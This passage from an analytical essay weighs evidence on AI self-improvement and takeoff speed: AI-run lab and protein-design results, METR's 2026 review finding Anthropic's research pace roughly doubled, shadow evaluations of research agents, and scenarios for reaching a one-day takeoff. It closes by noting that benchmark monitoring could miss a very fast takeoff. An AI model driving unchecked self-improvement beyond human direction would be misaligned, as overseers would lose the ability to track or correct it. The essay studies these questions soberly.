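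According to Research & Development World, the six rounds took six months, or about a month each, with little human intervention. Cell-free reactions usually take hours, so the chemistry for all six could fit into a week. The rest of the time presumably went on things like supplies, preparation and getting the system to work, which a better-organised laboratory could shorten. But even without delays between rounds, six successive reactions would be hard to fit into one day.

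The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the study's limitations significant. The reported saving is for a single fluorescent protein. The comparison with earlier work also can't show how much of the saving came from GPT-5's choices and how much from testing 36,000 mixtures.

Choosing better candidates to test can reduce the number of tests needed. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14 of them. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. At those rates, a laboratory would need to make an average of about three to five designs for each success, instead of about seven to ten. That saves money and materials, but it saves less time because a laboratory can make and test ten proteins at once.

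In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that depended more on searching than on experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. Anthropic says this would take an expert weeks or months. One copy noticed repeated pieces of DNA next to an enzyme gene in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement, which Anthropic named ART, resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes.

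Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and their first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. But Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the researchers have not determined what ART does, and that outside experts called the finding early and incremental. The finding had not yet passed peer review.

The credit is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing their results. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says they had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic answered that it did not train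 Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot access them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

If Claude did draw on his findings, the 21 hours don't include the years of human research it relied on. If it didn't, it found in less than a day a pattern that specialists had found only during a years-long project. Either way, it was searching DNA that people had already collected from oceans, soil and other places. The search is good evidence that AI can quickly find patterns in existing data. Finding out what ART does requires new experiments, which Anthropic had to run at the ordinary speed of a laboratory.

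### Skill and the ability to learn

Both sides of the argument about data mostly agree that new technology and its effects would lag behind the AI that makes them possible. Amodei, for example, expects the physical world to slow down even what he calls a "country of geniuses". The two sides disagree about general competence, and part of that disagreement depends on what counts as being good at something.

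Suppose an AI has mastered AI research and can learn any profession from as little experience as a human needs, but hasn't yet practised medicine or run a factory. If the ability to learn is enough to count as superintelligence, this AI may already qualify. A shortage of outside data would then hardly have delayed takeoff, because the AI could have worked on its learning algorithm entirely inside a data centre, subject to the limits on training and computing power. Someone who accepts Forethought's reply and uses this standard can still believe in a very fast takeoff.

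However, Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and an AI that still has to learn surgery doesn't yet outperform surgeons. It might learn quickly by reading, as Byrnes imagines, in subjects where people have written down most of what matters. In subjects that depend on unwritten skill or on slow results, it would first need to learn from recordings, users or experiments. By the DeepMind group's stricter standard, the AI would need this experience in almost every field. Real-world learning would then delay general superintelligence as well as its effects. The delay after the software explosion would be up to a year or so if Forethought is right, and several years if Reed is.

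## What AI-assisted research has shown by late 2026

The estimates of how long an AI would take to learn surgery or chip-making assume that the AI has already automated AI research. No such AI was publicly known in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. But Anthropic's staff were using AI for so much of their work that outsiders could start to measure its effect on the pace of research.

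### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, researchers from METR, the nonprofit that publishes time horizons, examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of past efficiency gains, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

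In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is a little less certain overall than this interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

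Outsiders could easily have missed this because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's public models could look like a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

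A benchmark index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means only that the models gained twice as many points per year. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down, a steady pace of research would look like acceleration. METR cautions that the index consists mainly of tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

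METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes an obvious alternative explanation. Even at a steady growth rate, though, Anthropic would have ended up with much more compute, so METR's result does not test whether software could improve explosively without new hardware.

### How much of the progress comes from AI

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers this estimate very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

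The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, so its share of all the research is smaller. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI would then account for about 38% of the progress Anthropic is making now. The same calculation gives 18% if the pace has only risen to 1.3, and 53% if it has risen to 3.

On these figures, Anthropic is probably still short of Bostrom's crossover, the point at which AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, though the upper end of METR's range would put the company just past it. The calculation is crude because people and AI work together, and removing either would reduce progress by more than the share credited to it. Most of AI's contribution also depends on human direction. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully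 autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether experiments limit AI research, and it counts somewhat against the objection that they do. But METR is not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A bottleneck that would appear only at 20 times today's pace might also be undetectable at twice the pace.

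Readers cannot check this part themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

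Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public when the report appeared. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies do give it access to their models.

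### Twelve times the productivity, twice the pace

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect than METR measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, people using Mythos 5 had estimated about half that.

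METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and respondents put little effort into them. Even if every answer were right, the company would not be making progress 12 times as fast.

Amdahl's law roughly explains why. If staff do their own work 12 times as fast and the company as a whole moves twice as fast, then about 45% of the original time went on things that have not sped up at all. Doubling the staff's speed from six to 12 times the original would have raised the company's pace by only about 9%. Even infinitely fast staff would raise it to no more than 2.2 times the original pace, unless they also found ways to reduce the waiting. These numbers depend on a poll that METR barely trusts, so 2.2 is not a forecast, but they show that a company can speed up only modestly even when its staff become far more productive.

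Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has made the related point that writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. For example, if programming takes 40% of a researcher's time, making it eight times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.5 times as fast.

The extra code is also likely to be less valuable per line. A researcher who only has time to write one analysis will write the most important one. If AI gives her time to write eight, the other seven are ones she would previously have skipped. Counting code therefore tends to overstate how much AI contributes, as does asking people how much faster AI lets them produce their current output.

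### Six days on an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents do research without human help, using a method called "shadow evaluations". The study used two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. AI agents received each paper's central research question, six days to work on it and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

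This design avoids two common problems. Most tests of AI research skill use narrow tasks that a computer can score, so they don't test the choice of what to investigate. Other researchers have sent AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, but reviewers are overworked and often disagree with one another. People who have written an unpublished paper know its question as well as anyone, and the agents could not have read the answer.

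The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help and ran hundreds of experiments. They did not make substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both resulting papers. Another run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

Poor judgment seems to have held the agents back more than a lack of experiments did. They settled on a direction within about ten hours, 7% of the time they had, and did not recognise that they needed different experiments. They finished with enough time and money to run more, whereas a researcher short of compute would have used all the compute available.

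This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about takeoff. It is evidence that AI in mid-2026 could not have carried on a research programme by itself. But poor judgment is a weakness in thinking, so a more capable AI might not have it. If judgment is the main thing AI still lacks, research could speed up a lot once AI acquires it, and only then would the limits on experiments become visible.

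Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question, though they would have had to be very biased to miss substantial progress. The agents also worked on a small budget by a company's standards. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's informal guess that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do. The agents left some of their compute unused, so more would not obviously have helped them, but a company could run many attempts from different starting points and let its staff pick the best.

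### Tasks with quick feedback

AI does far better when it can find out immediately whether an idea worked. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, its best model made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, the speedup had reached about 52 times, which means it doubled roughly every two and a half to three months.

Each attempt at this task is a complete experiment. The AI changes the code, runs it, checks the time and tries again, and a faster program is always better. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such number to improve. They had to decide which results mattered, and running hundreds of experiments could not give them the judgment to do that.

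The 52-fold gain also doesn't mean that AI could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast. A program that can be sped up that much must have started out very inefficient, and AI companies pay skilled engineers to remove such inefficiencies from the code they depend on. The 1% saving that AlphaEvolve achieved on a real training run is probably a better guide to how much inefficiency remains in that code.

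The contrast helps explain how METR could find that the pace had doubled at a company whose AI could not yet run a research project. People at Anthropic choose the directions, and AI does much of the engineering. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. While that remains true, every round of improvement includes human decisions that take hours or days, so a one-day takeoff could begin only after AI can make those decisions too.

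### Whether the loop sustains itself

Two analyses from September 2026 found that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research was too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop was five to ten times too weak and interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining and asked companies to publish their research spending.

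METR's report, which appeared after both analyses, weakens the case that AI contributes very little. The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Someone who judged the loop only by public models could not have seen much of what METR saw.

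But even a real doubling of the pace may not be self-sustaining. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models improved at a roughly steady rate while the company kept adding staff and chips. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, some of that growth was needed just to keep progress steady. AI's help was in addition to that growth. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating even if the company stopped hiring and buying chips, which requires returns to research effort (r) above 1.

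METR's published figures don't show whether r is that high, so Cunningham and colleagues may still be right. Naam's conclusion may also be right, but a factor of five to ten now looks harder to defend, at least for Anthropic.

Mowshowitz interprets the same report much more boldly. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's measurements of the share of its research that Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The last tasks that AI takes over may also be the hardest, such as choosing a research direction, so the share could level off before reaching 100%.

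### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a formal reason to measure how fast its models improve. Its safety policy requires extra precautions when AI helps double that pace, defined as two years of ordinary progress within one year. Automation has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so more staff or compute alone would not meet the threshold. The trend also has to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

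In a public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed that report and a private version with more data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, so Anthropic's "less than two" was only just correct, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

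On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who compared successive versions of the filing, points out that Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The announcement is a forecast by people with excellent information, but outsiders can't examine the reasons for it.

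On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website, and the company was still promising further reports.

### From a doubled pace to a single day

A company working at twice its old pace makes two days' worth of progress in a day. A one-day takeoff would need far more, so the main question is what happens to the pace next. The three possibilities in the table all start from a doubled pace and are illustrations, not forecasts.

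| What happens to the pace | Ten times the old pace after | A year's progress in a day after |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | never | never |
| It doubles every year | 2.3 years | 7.5 years |
| It doubles with every further two years' worth of progress | 14 months | 17 months |

In the last row, the feedback gets stronger as AI improves, so each doubling of the pace arrives sooner than the one before. METR's main comparison cannot distinguish between these cases, because it compares one average from before October 2025 with another from the year after. Signs of a further recent increase are weak evidence against the first row. Repeating the measurement in 2027 would provide much more evidence.

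Even in the last row, the takeoff lasts more than a day. The pace would reach a year's progress per day only after 17 months, and by then the models would already have made about 15 years' progress at the old rate. They might well have become superintelligent along the way. Like Chan and colleagues' curve, the row leaves out the time that training runs take.

Anthropic's recent models give some idea of how long rounds of improvement take now. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. That is about one model every month or two. The training runs may have overlapped, so these dates don't show how long each run took or whether each model helped build the next. But a series of improved models within a day would need intervals tens or hundreds of times shorter, and nothing in METR's published findings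 suggests that such a change has begun.

This evidence is mainly relevant to Yudkowsky's version of a one-day takeoff, in which repeated self-improvement accelerates. It shows that the self-improvement loop exists and is now strong enough to measure, that people still direct it, and that each round still takes weeks. It has little relevance to Byrnes's version, because an index of how fast language models are improving would give no warning of a new kind of algorithm.

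The measurements are also too slow to detect a very fast takeoff while it is happening. A model's benchmark scores reflect research that was finished before the model could be tested, and researchers need scores from several models to recognise a new trend. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. A much larger acceleration that took only days could be over before the next model was ready to test.
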